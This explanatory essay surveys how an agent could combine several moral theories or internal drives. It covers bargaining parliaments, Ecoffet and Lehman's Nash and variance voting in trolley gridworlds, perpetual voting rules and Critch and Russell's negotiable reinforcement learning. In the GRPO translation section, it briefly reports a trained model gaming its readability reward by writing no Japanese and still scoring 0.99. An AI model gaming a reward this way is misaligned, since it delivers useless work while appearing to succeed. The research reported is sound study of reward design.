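Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the voting with bargaining theory. The moral theories are the players, and the outcome is the Nash solution, which maximises the credence-weighted product of their gains. This doesn't require a common unit of value, but someone must choose the disagreement point, which is what each theory gets if they don't agree. One candidate is the expected result of random dictatorship. The choice matters for fanaticism. If the disagreement point is terrible for the leading theory, that theory is in a weak bargaining position, and one with tiny credence can win.

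Their other worry is that the method ranks a coin toss as highly as a real compromise. Suppose a donor is torn between charities for people and charities for animals, and under each theory a donation's value is proportional to its size. The method then ranks dividing the money equally with tossing a suitably weighted coin for all of it. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one way of maximising expected choiceworthiness. The published version, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, describes bargaining as neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

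Kaczmarek and colleagues instead give each theory a share of the person's resources equal to its credence. Each theory can spend its share as it likes, and makes a deal only if the deal improves on that. Suppose a donor's credence is split equally between a theory that favours creating more happy people and one that opposes creating anyone. If one theory spent its half on fertility treatment and the other spent its half on contraception, the effects would cancel out and both would score 0. Spending everything on malaria nets scores 3 for each, so they agree to that. When no such deal exists, the donor divides the money, which protects a minority theory more securely than a vote. The protection is weaker when the choice can't be divided, as with the runaway trolley.

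### Parliaments in software

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built a tool that lets users fill a parliament with worldviews, choose from 19 hypothetical charity projects and try out different decision rules. In one test, the delegates roughly matched the views that effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with their resources) reported in a 2019 survey. About two thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of some kind.

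| Rule | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| Favourite theory | Preventing global catastrophes |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | A broad mix |
| Proportional shares or Nash bargaining | The broadest mix |

The delegates and projects were the same each time, so the differences come from the rules. Rethink Priorities concludes that uncertainty about moral theories leads to further uncertainty about how to combine them. Its researchers also found it difficult to agree on the scores.

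Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler propose a parliament in which AI models act as the delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. These delegates might be harder to keep ignorant of the voting rule than imaginary ones, because a model that had read about the rule or seen the results of earlier votes could work out that there was no lottery. A majority delegate would then have no reason to compromise.

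Fixed seats may also be unsuitable for a machine whose theories are more reliable in some situations than in others. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) return to the firefighting robot, now in a hospital in a blockaded country. It can rescue a patient in one room or save a stock of insulin in another, which many diabetics may need. Whether the insulin matters more depends on how long the blockade lasts, and the robot has little time to estimate that. Szabo and Modgil argue that the robot should therefore give utilitarianism less credence when judging the insulin room, but not the patient's room.

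If credence in a moral theory can vary between actions, an agent may choose an action that every theory ranks lower than an alternative. Suppose utilitarianism scores two actions 10 and 9, and deontology scores them 2 and 1. If utilitarianism has 10 percent credence for the first action and 50 percent for the second, with the rest going to deontology, the weighted averages are 2.8 and 5, so the agent takes the second. This violates Arrow's weak Pareto condition. Szabo and Modgil compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and argue that it is not necessarily a fault. In a parliament, however, the number of seats would change with the option under discussion, and the delegates could no longer rely on a fixed share of votes when they bargain.

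## An agent trained under several moral theories

The delegates in a moral parliament are imaginary, so philosophers can disagree about how they would bargain. Ecoffet and Lehman built a learning agent that can be tested. They gave each moral theory a vote within the agent, trained it on versions of the trolley problem and recorded what it chose. They tried two voting rules, and neither passed all of their tests.

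In this setup, each theory scores every step the agent takes, as a reward function does in ordinary reinforcement learning. Theory i's Q-value, Q_i(s, a), assumes that the agent follows the compromise rule after taking action a in situation s. Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty usually treat an option as a complete way the world could go, but a robot can only choose small moves, such as one step to the left. Most of these moves matter morally only because of what they lead to.

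### Proportional say

When two theories have comparable scores, Ecoffet and Lehman would merge them by maximising expected choiceworthiness. For theories whose scores aren't comparable, they propose a principle of proportional say, which holds that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the scale of its scores. Every theory gets the same voting budget, and votes use it up at the same rate for all of them. The agent then multiplies each theory's votes by that theory's credence.

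Giving bigger budgets to theories with more credence isn't always equivalent to multiplying their votes by credence afterward. Suppose a vote uses up the square of its size, so that a budget of 0.4 allows a vote of √0.4 = 0.63. With 40 percent credence in deontology and 60 percent in utilitarianism, utilitarianism wins by 0.77 to 0.63. But if deontology is split into two versions, each with 20 percent credence, that agree completely about the case at hand, each version can cast a vote of 0.45, and together they win by 0.89 to 0.77. Multiplying by credence after the vote avoids this problem.

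### The trolley worlds

The experiments use gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. A runaway trolley moves one square to the right at each step, towards X people on the track. If the agent is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley turns and hits one bystander instead. Under utilitarianism, all harm counts, so switching scores −1 and doing nothing scores −X. Under deontology, only harm the agent causes counts, so switching scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0.

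Ecoffet and Lehman drew a new X between 1 and 10 for each training episode (one run of the world from start to finish) and also varied the credences. The networks receive the credences as inputs, so a designer who changes their mind about ethics can adjust the agent without retraining it. After 10 million steps of training, Ecoffet and Lehman mapped the agent's choice for 300 values of X and 300 divisions of credence. They ran each variant only once and read the results off the maps, so the experiments show patterns rather than precise measurements.

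### Voting with a budget

In the first rule, Nash voting, each theory has its own neural network that votes on its behalf. At every step, the network casts a vote of any size for or against each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total. Larger votes use up more of the network's budget, which has to last the whole episode. Each network learns by trial and error to get the best outcome for its own theory, in competition with the other. The name refers to Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and not to the Nash bargaining solution.

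Ecoffet and Lehman give an example in the slides for their conference talk. One theory has 20 percent credence and 3.5 left in its budget. It votes 1 for doing nothing and −2 for switching, which uses 3 of its budget. The other theory has 80 percent credence and 2.1 left. It votes −0.5 for doing nothing and 1 for switching, which uses 1.5. Weighted by credence, the votes total −0.2 for doing nothing and 0.4 for switching, so the agent switches. The first theory has 0.5 left for later decisions and the second has 0.6.

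Under this rule, the theory with more credence won in the basic trolley world whatever X was, so the stakes had no effect on the outcome. When X is only slightly above 1, switching gains little under utilitarianism, and one would expect deontology to prevail unless its credence is very low. When X is large, a modest credence in utilitarianism should be enough. The stakes had no effect because the episode contains only one real decision and unspent votes are worthless afterwards, so both networks spend all their votes on it, however little is at stake for them.

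The rule also never produced a compromise. In a second world, the agent can push a large man onto the track to stop the trolley, and switching harms two people instead of one.

| Theory | Push the man | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Switching is the compromise option. It is nearly as good as pushing the man by utilitarian standards and nearly as good as doing nothing by deontological ones. Under Nash voting, the agent either pushed him or did nothing, apart from minor artefacts in the map.

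Both failures come from tactical voting, in which a voter casts whatever votes help it most rather than votes that reflect its preferences. Suppose utilitarianism has 55 percent credence and a budget of 1. Its network can put the whole budget on pushing, which gives pushing a lead of 0.55 over switching. The deontological network can vote for switching, against pushing, or some of each, but it can reduce that lead by only 0.45. Pushing therefore wins, even if switching, the compromise, is almost as good by utilitarian standards.

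This tactic works best against a known opponent. In another experiment, Ecoffet and Lehman assigned roles at random during training, so each network had to represent utilitarianism, deontology or an altered deontology that treats switching as worse than pushing. When they then tested utilitarianism against ordinary deontology, the agent sometimes switched. They conclude that the voters had failed to compromise partly because they knew their opponent too well. Newberry and Ord's delegates must also be kept ignorant, but of the voting rule rather than each other.

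### Saving votes for later

When an episode contained two trolley problems in a row, with a new X for the second, the agent took some account of the stakes in the first problem, because votes used there were unavailable for the second. If X is 2 in the first problem, utilitarianism has one person's harm at stake there and an average of 4.5 people's harm in the second, so its network does better to save most of its budget. In the second problem, the network has no reason to save votes.

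A longer run of decisions would also give a minority theory a better chance. Suppose one theory has 20 percent credence and the other 80 percent, each has a budget of 1 weighted by its credence, and the majority spreads its votes evenly. Over two decisions, the majority's votes count for 0.4 each time, so the minority can't win either decision. Over five, they count for 0.16 each time, so the minority can win one decision by putting its whole 0.2 there. How often it succeeds in practice depends on whether the majority can guess which decision the minority will choose.

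Budgets may create bad incentives too. Ecoffet and Lehman wonder whether a theory could gain by steering the agent into situations that are critical for its rival, so that the rival runs out of votes, but they did not test this. Training was also unstable in some cases, and for those they published the map they judged most representative of the equilibrium. When the agent faced two of the push-or-switch problems in a row, the votes never settled, and it is unclear whether a stable equilibrium exists.

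### Votes that must match preferences

The second rule, variance voting, removes the choice of how to vote. The agent computes each theory's votes directly from its Q-values in three steps:

- μ_i(s) is the average of Q_i(s, a) over the available actions.
- σ_i² is the average of (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s))², taken over the actions and over the situations the agent encounters.
- The vote is V_i(s, a) = (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s)) / √(σ_i² + ε), where ε is one millionth and prevents division by zero for a theory that is always indifferent.

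The agent then takes the action with the highest value of

C_1 V_1(s, a) + … + C_n V_n(s, a),

where C_i is the credence in theory i. Ecoffet and Lehman derive the formula from Nash voting. If votes cost their square, a theory has to submit a rescaled and shifted copy of its Q-values, and the sequence of situations is fixed, then these are the votes that make the most of its budget. The last assumption is a strong one, since the votes are supposed to determine where the agent goes.

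Multiplying a theory's scores by ten multiplies both Q_i − μ_i and σ_i by ten, so the votes stay the same (apart from the negligible effect of ε). With a plain weighted sum, the same rescaling can change what the agent does. Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents with deontology's score for switching set at −1 and at −10, which express the same preferences. The agents behaved very differently in the two cases under the weighted sum, but not under variance voting.

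The table shows the size of the effect in a simplified calculation that treats the basic trolley problem as a single choice, with X spread evenly between 1 and 10. It gives the credence in utilitarianism above which the agent switches. The gridworlds require several moves, so the trained agents' thresholds may differ from these figures.

| Rule | X = 2 | X = 5 | X = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 50% | 20% | 10% |
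| Weighted sum, deontology × 10 | 91% | 71% | 53% |
| Nash voting, one decision | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Variance voting, either scale | 84% | 57% | 37% |

Variance voting responds to the stakes here because σ is an average over many episodes, so a theory's vote is large in episodes where more is at stake for it than usual. The threshold would be 50 percent whether X were 5 in every episode or 10 in every episode. The rule can give a theory more weight in decisions that matter more to it than its other decisions do, but because it ignores scale, it can't give a theory more weight when everything matters more to it than to another theory.

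Variance voting also produced the compromise in the world with the large man. On the same simplified calculation, when X is 6, the agent switches if the credence in utilitarianism is between 25 and 80 percent. When X is 3, the range shrinks to 57 to 80 percent, because doing nothing is then less harmful. The trained agent behaved similarly, choosing the compromise when the credences were fairly close and more often as the stakes rose.

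### An option that nobody wants

The third test adds an action that harms a great many people, which scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. Unlike the doomsday button in the argument against lotteries, this action is favoured by no theory here, so adding it shouldn't affect the choice between switching and doing nothing. But under variance voting, the agent did nothing in many cases where it had switched before.

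The disaster increases σ for both theories, but much more for utilitarianism, whose other votes shrink accordingly. In the simplified calculation, utilitarianism's σ rises from 2.6 to 140 and deontology's from 0.5 to 4.5. In effect, most of utilitarianism's voting weight now goes toward opposing a disaster that was never going to happen. With ten people on the track, the agent now switches only if it has more than 78 percent credence in utilitarianism, compared with 37 percent before.

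This violates Arrow's independence condition. Ecoffet and Lehman accept the violation in exchange for satisfying his Pareto condition, which variance voting does once learning has settled. Removing the disaster from the options before the vote would work in this case, but the problem would return if a third theory with tiny credence favoured the disaster, because then not every theory would reject it. Nash voting passed the test, since neither network needs to use votes against an action that no theory supports.

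For an agent made of drives, this effect is most dangerous to a drive concerned with catastrophes. A robot near a staircase can always throw itself down. If the drive to avoid damage penalizes that option enormously, its votes on everyday wear and tear become tiny.

### Three drives on an equal footing

In the three-drive example, the drives' scores can serve as Q-values. Dividing each drive's scores by their spread over the three options, as if every decision were like this one, gives these votes:

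| Drive | Weight | Fast | Careful | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the task | 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.32 | −1.35 |
| Save effort | 0.3 | 0.98 | −1.37 | 0.39 |
| Avoid damage | 0.2 | −1.41 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Weighted total | | 0.53 | −0.14 | −0.39 |

The robot works fast, as it did under the plain weighted sum. It also works fast with equal weights, where the votes add up to 0.61 for Fast, −0.13 for Halt and −0.48 for Careful, even though the plain sum with equal weights chose Careful. Normalising hurts Careful, the compromise, because that option scores lowest on the drive to save effort. This drive's scores range only from 5 to 9, but the rule stretches them until they count for as much as the other drives' scores, which range from 0 to 9 or 10.

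The drive to avoid damage is overridden even with equal weights. The other two drives' combined votes favour Fast over Halt by 2.98 and over Careful by 3.07. With three options, one drive's normalised votes for any two of them can differ by at most 2.45, so no set of scores for the damage drive would change the outcome. Nash voting would not help in a single decision, because the other two drives would use their budgets to vote for Fast, and the damage drive's budget could cancel only one of theirs.

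The result changes if the damage drive is seldom active. Suppose it is indifferent in nine decisions out of ten, while the other two drives always have as much at stake as they do here. The damage drive's average variance is then a tenth as large, and its votes in this decision are about 3.2 times as large. With the original weights, the totals become 0.11 for Careful, −0.04 for Halt and −0.08 for Fast, so the robot works carefully. If the damage drive were active in only one decision in fifty, the robot would halt.

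Variance voting therefore protects a drive that rarely matters, even if that drive has little weight, but it does nothing for one that is routinely outnumbered. It also amplifies a drive that has slight preferences about everything, because a small spread in scores counts as much as a large one.

### Control that a theory expects but does not have

Adding the learners' Q-values works only if each learner predicts what the agent will really do, and the same is true of the votes here. Ecoffet and Lehman test this requirement in a world where a guard protects the large man, and the agent must lie to the guard before it can push the man. Under utilitarianism the lie itself doesn't matter, while under deontology it is mildly wrong and the push is seriously wrong. Lying and then not pushing is pointless under both theories.

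When the theories were trained with Q-learning, the agent often told the lie and then did not push. Utilitarianism voted strongly for the lie because its Q-values were calculated as if it would also control the next move, but it then lost the vote on pushing. With Sarsa, this rarely happened, and Ecoffet and Lehman attribute the remaining cases to imperfect training.

Even with Sarsa, variance voting may not stabilize. The agent's choices determine which situations it visits, and those situations affect σ and therefore the votes. In one constructed example, two equally credible theories disagree about the first move by 100 points each. Whichever theory wins, the agent arrives in a situation where the winner has slightly more at stake than the loser. The winner's variance is then 1,300 and the loser's is 1,252, so the winner's votes shrink and the loser takes over. The same thing then happens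 in reverse, and the cycle repeats forever. An agent that chose each first move half the time would be stable. Ecoffet and Lehman outlined an algorithm that might learn to do this but did not test it.

### Normalised rewards in language models

A similar rule has since appeared in language model training, where the competing scores are usually for qualities such as accuracy and readability rather than for moral theories. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show in *MO-GRPO* that when GRPO adds up several uncorrelated rewards, each reward's correlation with the training signal is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the model learns almost entirely from the second. If the trainer standardises each reward first, as Liu and colleagues do, both correlations are 0.71.

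They trained a small Llama model to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability measure penalises difficult Japanese words. Under plain GRPO, the model learned to avoid them so thoroughly that in one example it wrote no Japanese and still scored 0.99 for readability.

| Model | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to the original |
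|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| Plain GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 36% |
| Each reward normalised | 0.66 | 0.69 | 69% |

The last column comes from another language model, which compared translations and was not used in the training. Accuracy was the minority drive here because its scores varied less, and normalising was enough to protect it.

Variance voting measures a reward's spread across all situations, but both teams measure it among several answers to the same prompt. If a model writes two answers that differ slightly in readability and enormously in accuracy, this version of the rule makes the two differences equally large. A reward therefore can't count for more on the prompts where its scores differ most. Variance voting protected the seldom-active drive by letting it count for more in such situations.

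### Where the credences come from

Ecoffet and Lehman take the credences as given, for example from a survey. A voting rule can do little for a theory that starts with almost no credence, and language models may give some theories that little. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, in *Dropouts in Confidence*, start from evidence that these models give overconfident answers, whereas people are often quite uncertain about moral dilemmas. When they made models less confident, the models' decisions agreed better with people's.

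In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) train an agent on its ordinary task, then fine-tune it on moral feedback from a language model instead of humans. The language model judges possible actions from five perspectives: consequences, duties, virtue, care and social justice. They combine these judgements with a method that measures how far the perspectives diverge. In its usual form, the method gives less weight to a source that disagrees with the rest. This is sensible for faulty sensors, but it would reduce a minority theory's influence simply because it disagrees with the other theories.

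Credences may also need to vary with the action. Szabo and Modgil multiply a theory's credence by a measure of how reliable its verdict on each action is, then rescale the results to add up to 1. If their firefighting robot starts with 60 percent credence in utilitarianism, and utilitarianism's verdict on the insulin room has a reliability of 0.1, the robot's credence in utilitarianism falls to 13 percent for that room. The proof that variance voting satisfies the Pareto condition assumes the same credences for every action, so it would not cover this robot.

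### Reasons that a score leaves out

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) doubt that a single score per theory is enough. They argue that a moral reward function leaves room for only one kind of moral reason. Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for dinner and breaks the promise to save a drowning child. The promise still counts for something, which is why the person should apologise. An agent that keeps separate Q-values for each theory preserves part of this information, because a designer can see which theory lost and by how much. But the designer can't tell from deontology's −4 for pushing the man which duty the agent would be breaking.

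*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) lets moral theories represent a situation differently. Utilitarianism can use numbers, while deontology analyses duties and virtue ethics looks at character. The planner compares sequences of actions by hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson that involves imagining how a decision would look from each of its possible outcomes and asking whether one could still defend it. The paper applies the planner to whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. A duty can then count against a plan without first being given a score, which either of Ecoffet and Lehman's rules would require.

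## Sharing a run of decisions in proportion

A drive that is routinely outnumbered can lose every decision under variance voting, because the rule doesn't account for which drives won before. Most agents make many decisions, so they can track past wins and let the minority drive win some of the time.

Suppose drive A has a weight of 0.7, drive B has a weight of 0.3, and they disagree about ten equally important decisions. Under a weighted vote, A wins all ten. Suppose instead that each drive gains credit equal to its weight before every decision. The drive with more credit decides, then loses 1 credit.

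| Decision | A's credit | B's credit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | A |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | B |
| 3 | 1.1 | −0.1 | A |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | A |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A (tie) |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | B |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | A |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | A |
| 9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | B |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.0 | A |

The split is 7 to 3. After the tenth case, both credits are back at zero and the cycle repeats. If the tie goes to B instead, B decides the fifth case rather than the sixth, but the split stays the same.

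Drawing the winner at random each time, with a 30 percent chance for B, would also give B three decisions on average, but B would get none in 2.8 percent of runs.

### Voting with a memory

*Perpetual Voting* (Lackner, 2020) introduced voting rules that take past decisions into account. In its example, five friends have dinner every week. Three prefer French food and two prefer Indian, so a majority vote picks French every time, although splitting the dinners 60–40 would be fairer. Each voter only approves or disapproves of each option, so strength of preference has no effect.

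One of his rules, Perpetual Consensus, extends the credit scheme to voters whose preferences change. Each of n voters gains 1 credit per round, and the rule deducts a total of n credits, split among the voters who have positive credit and approve the winning option. Lackner and Maly (2021) show in *Perpetual Voting* that when preferences are fixed and each voter approves one option, the rule matches a method for dividing parliamentary seats derived from the work of the logician Gottlob Frege. The table above shows that method with two parties.

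Lackner tests eight rules against three conditions: groups with fixed preferences should win in proportion to their size, unanimous decisions should not affect later ones, and no voter should go without a win for longer than some fixed number of rounds. Only Perpetual Consensus meets all three. A simpler rule, which gives each voter a weight of 1/(1 + wins), is proportional but allows losing streaks of any length. If hunger wins 99 decisions during an easy summer, its weight in autumn is 1/100, and it may lose for a long time to drives that won less.

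Raising a drive's weight each time it loses instead makes the original weights eventually stop mattering. If a drive's weight grows by 10 percent with each loss, B loses the first nine decisions, then its weight passes A's and the two drives alternate, so the split tends towards 50–50. Lackner and Maly (2023), in *Proportional Decisions in Perpetual Voting*, prove that no rule whose weights depend only on losses is proportional.

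### Floors and ceilings

If a drive has weight w and always wants the same thing, its fair share of k decisions is wk. A rule satisfies lower quota if the drive always gets at least wk rounded down, and upper quota if it never gets more than wk rounded up. The credit rule satisfies upper quota. With two drives it also satisfies lower quota, because limiting how many decisions one drive gets guarantees the rest to the other. Lower quota still holds with three drives but can fail with more.

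Perpetual Phragmén, named after a nineteenth-century Swedish proposal for electing members of parliament, satisfies lower quota but not upper quota. Each decision creates a load of 1, which the rule divides among the winning option's supporters to keep the heaviest load as small as possible.

The ceiling can matter more for minority drives. Suppose one drive has weight 0.72, four others have weight 0.07 each, and all five want different things. Over ten decisions, each weak drive's fair share is 0.7, which rounds down to zero. Phragmén's rule gives the strong drive all ten decisions. The credit rule gives it seven and gives three of the weak drives one each.

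When preferences change from round to round, it may be impossible to guarantee every voter even a modest share of wins. Lackner imagines a series of yes-or-no decisions with one voter for every possible series of answers. In each round, half the voters agree with any given voter, but whatever the group decides, one voter loses every round. With three decisions, this takes only eight voters.

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) therefore studies guarantees for groups whose members agree. A group agrees in a round if all its members approve some common option. The paper considers groups that agree in k rounds and contain at least ℓn/k of the n voters, where ℓ is a whole number.

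- Proportional justified representation (PJR) requires at least ℓ decisions that someone in the group approves.
- Extended justified representation (EJR) requires that some single member of the group approves at least ℓ decisions.

The weak versions apply only to groups that agree in every round. The rules differ in how much they must know about the future:

| Rule | What it must know | Strongest guarantees |
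|---|---|---|
| Phragmén | Past and present preferences | PJR |
| Method of Equal Shares | Also the number of rounds | Weak EJR |
| Proportional Approval Voting | All preferences in all rounds | EJR |

The Method of Equal Shares gives each voter a budget to spend on decisions. It fails PJR because voters who agree only in early rounds may lose those rounds, then have no common option in later rounds to spend their remaining budget on. Proportional Approval Voting gives a voter 1 point for a first win, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on, and picks the series of decisions with the highest total. Elkind and colleagues later showed that no rule can guarantee EJR without information about future preferences.

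One can apply these guarantees to drives by treating a drive of weight 0.3 as three identical voters out of ten. PJR and EJR then give a single drive the same guarantee. If a drive of weight w has an acceptable option in k rounds, it gets at least wk satisfactory decisions, rounded down. This does little for a drive that is rarely active. If a drive of weight 0.2 cares about only four decisions in a hundred, its share of those four is 0.8, which rounds down to zero. Counting the other 96 as decisions it approves doesn't help either, because they already exceed its quota of 20.

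### Keeping every drive's losses low

A proportional rule still lets a drive with a small weight lose most of the time. Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer (2025), in *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting*, ask when a rule can keep everyone's losses low. If two voters always disagree, one of them must lose at least half the time, so a rule can keep everyone's losses low only if conflicts are rare.

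With two options per round, let C be the largest number of rounds in which any one pair of voters has no option they both approve. Kozachinskiy and colleagues start every voter with a weight of 1, multiply it by 1 + ε after each loss, and choose the option that adds least to the total weight. Over T rounds with N voters and a suitable ε, no voter loses more than a constant times

T^(2/3) (2C ln N)^(1/3)

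decisions. If C stays fixed while T grows, the share of decisions that any voter loses shrinks towards zero.

Majority voting gives no such protection, even if no two drives clash more than once. Suppose one drive objects to the first option in every round, and each time two new drives object to the second. The lone drive loses every vote by two to one. Always favouring the drive that has lost most often doesn't work either, because some drive can still lose about half the rounds. The successful rule gives past losers more weight without letting the worst-off drive decide alone.

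### Decisions of unequal importance

The credit rule deducts the same amount of credit for every decision. In the ten-decision example, suppose B is a drive to avoid damage and the eighth decision is whether to go near a staircase. B values that decision at 10 points and the other nine at 1 point each. It wins the second, sixth and ninth decisions but loses the eighth, so it gets 3 of a possible 19 points.

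In *Fair Public Decision Making*, Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016) have each of n players score the options on every issue. A player's proportional share is 1/n of the total it would get by deciding everything alone. No rule can always guarantee every player this share, because with a single issue somebody may get nothing. Conitzer and colleagues therefore propose weaker standards, including "proportionality up to one issue", which requires that each player would reach its share if one decision changed in its favour.

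Taking turns, with each player in turn settling any open issue it likes, meets this standard. If A settles the staircase first, B gets five minor decisions worth 5 points in all, below its proportional share of 9.5. The standard is still met because changing the staircase decision would raise B's total to 15. The issue that the standard exempts can therefore be the one that destroys the robot. Taking turns also isn't Pareto optimal, and it requires all the issues to be known in advance.

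Storable votes need less foresight. In *Storable votes*, Casella (2005) proposed letting committee members save votes from one meeting for a later one that matters more to them. If A spends 0.7 votes on every decision and B saves its 0.3, B has 2.4 votes by the eighth decision and easily outvotes A on the staircase. The vote budgets that Ecoffet and Lehman gave to moral theories work similarly.

Casella's 2002 working paper suggests that storing votes raises expected welfare if there are enough voters, if their preferences aren't too polarised, or if the series of decisions is long enough. Two drives that always disagree don't meet either of the first two conditions, so the case for storable votes inside one agent rests mainly on the length of the series. Using the votes well may not be difficult. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006), people did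 not play the optimal strategies, but they cast more votes when they cared more, and the results came very close to the theoretical prediction.

### When the voters share one body

Social choice theorists designed these rules for groups of people, such as friends choosing restaurants and departments hiring staff. But Chandak and colleagues list moral uncertainty among the possible uses, where proportional voting could replace the bargaining in Bostrom's parliament. In an experiment closer to the case of a single machine, they trained a separate model of each country's answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars, then had the models vote on new dilemmas. Unless the models already agreed, proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly than one model trained on everyone's answers. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) makes the same distinction between applying one collective scoring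 rule repeatedly and aggregating preferences afresh for each decision.

Those dilemmas were independent of each other, but an agent's actions usually aren't. Suppose an animal stands in a corridor with food five steps to the right and water five steps to the left. Hunger has a weight of 0.7 and thirst 0.3, and the credit rule assigns each step to one of the two drives. In ten steps the animal takes seven to the right and three to the left, in proportion to the weights. It never gets more than four steps from where it started, so it neither eats nor drinks, although either drive alone would have reached its goal in five steps.

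Charging credit for whole trips solves this, but it makes the losing drive wait longer. A return trip takes ten steps, and in the schedule above B waits through three of A's turns in a row, so thirst would go thirty steps without a turn. Newberry and Ord's parliament involves a similar choice between voting on decisions one at a time and voting on them together. *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (2024) starts from the problem that when decisions constrain each other, there may be no outcome that meets the usual standards of proportionality. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that the issues in many of their proposed uses are not fully separable, and suggest that voters can adjust their preferences as decisions are made.

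Sharing also works badly when losses can't be undone. In the three-drive example, suppose each drive approves the options it scores at 6 or more. Perpetual Consensus then picks Fast, Careful, Halt, Fast, Careful and Fast in the first six decisions. The drive to avoid damage approves three of these, compared with none under the weighted sum. But if working fast once can break the robot, getting an approved option half the time doesn't prevent the damage. Lowering the approval threshold to 5 makes Careful acceptable to all three drives, so the robot works carefully every time.

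The rules also need a policy for indifferent drives. Under Perpetual Consensus, a drive that approves everything spends credits on every decision, so it saves nothing for the few that matter to it. If it could sit out quiet rounds, a drive of weight 0.2 would save 4 credits in twenty rounds, enough to win four decisions. After a thousand quiet rounds it would have 200 credits and could control the next 250 decisions, so a designer would probably want to cap savings. Lackner warns that human voters may also feign indifference to an option that is sure to win, so that its win doesn't count against them. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) addresses the related problem of voters who miss some rounds by having artificial delegates represent them.

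### Giving weight to the better predictor

Credit schemes give more influence to drives that have been losing, but influence can also shift towards subagents whose predictions come true. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a robot that serves two people, or principals, with different goals and different beliefs. Alice is 90 percent sure that a cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30, so splitting it gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. This is in effect a bet between them, and a robot that maximises a fixed-weight sum of their utilities after seeing the cake cannot carry it out.

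A policy is Pareto optimal here if no other policy is better for one principal, by that principal's own beliefs, without being worse for the other. Critch and Russell prove that such a policy always picks the action that maximises

w₁ P₁(h) E₁(a) + w₂ P₂(h) E₂(a).

Here w is a principal's starting weight and h is what the robot has observed so far. P(h) is the probability the principal assigned to those observations, given the robot's actions. E(a) is how well the principal expects action a to turn out for them. The factor P(h) appears because each principal judges the policy in advance and cares more about how the robot will act in situations they think likely. When the principals have the same beliefs, their values of P(h) are equal and the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

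Suppose a robot's drive to explore has a weight of 0.7 and its drive to avoid damage has a weight of 0.3. The robot is on a two-step climb. At each step, the exploration drive's model gives a 40 percent chance of slipping, and the damage-avoidance drive's model gives 80 percent. After each step, the robot either goes on, which gives the exploration drive 1 point, or turns back, which gives the damage-avoidance drive 1 point.

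| Observed so far | Explore | Avoid damage | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 0.54 | 0.46 | Go on |
| No slip | 0.88 | 0.12 | Go on |
| Two slips | 0.37 | 0.63 | Turn back |
| One slip in two steps | 0.78 | 0.22 | Go on |
| No slips in two steps | 0.95 | 0.05 | Go on |

After two slips, for instance, the products are 0.7 × 0.4² = 0.112 and 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.192, which the table shows rescaled to add up to 1. The explore drive gives two slips a 16 percent chance, so it expects to lose 0.16 points from the arrangement, while the damage drive gives them a 64 percent chance and expects to gain 0.64. Both drives therefore consider the arrangement a good deal, and the minority drive takes control if its warnings prove accurate.

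Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built such an agent and put it on a simulated frozen lake with two goals. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every move succeeds. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed moves fail 20 percent of the time. On a lake where moves always succeeded, the agent set off for goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight successes in a row. On a slippery lake, its first move failed. The first principal had thought failure impossible, so that principal's weight fell to zero and could never recover.

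### Whether a poor predictor loses fairly

Desai and colleagues also found that the second principal expected to get much less once the agent turned away from goal 2, and they note that losing parties may then be tempted to end the cooperation. If two people knew each other's beliefs and accepted the policy, the loser has lost a bet and has little ground for complaint, but a drive usually hasn't accepted any policy. Pareto optimality doesn't protect the drive either, because a policy that ignores one player completely can be Pareto optimal, as Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*.

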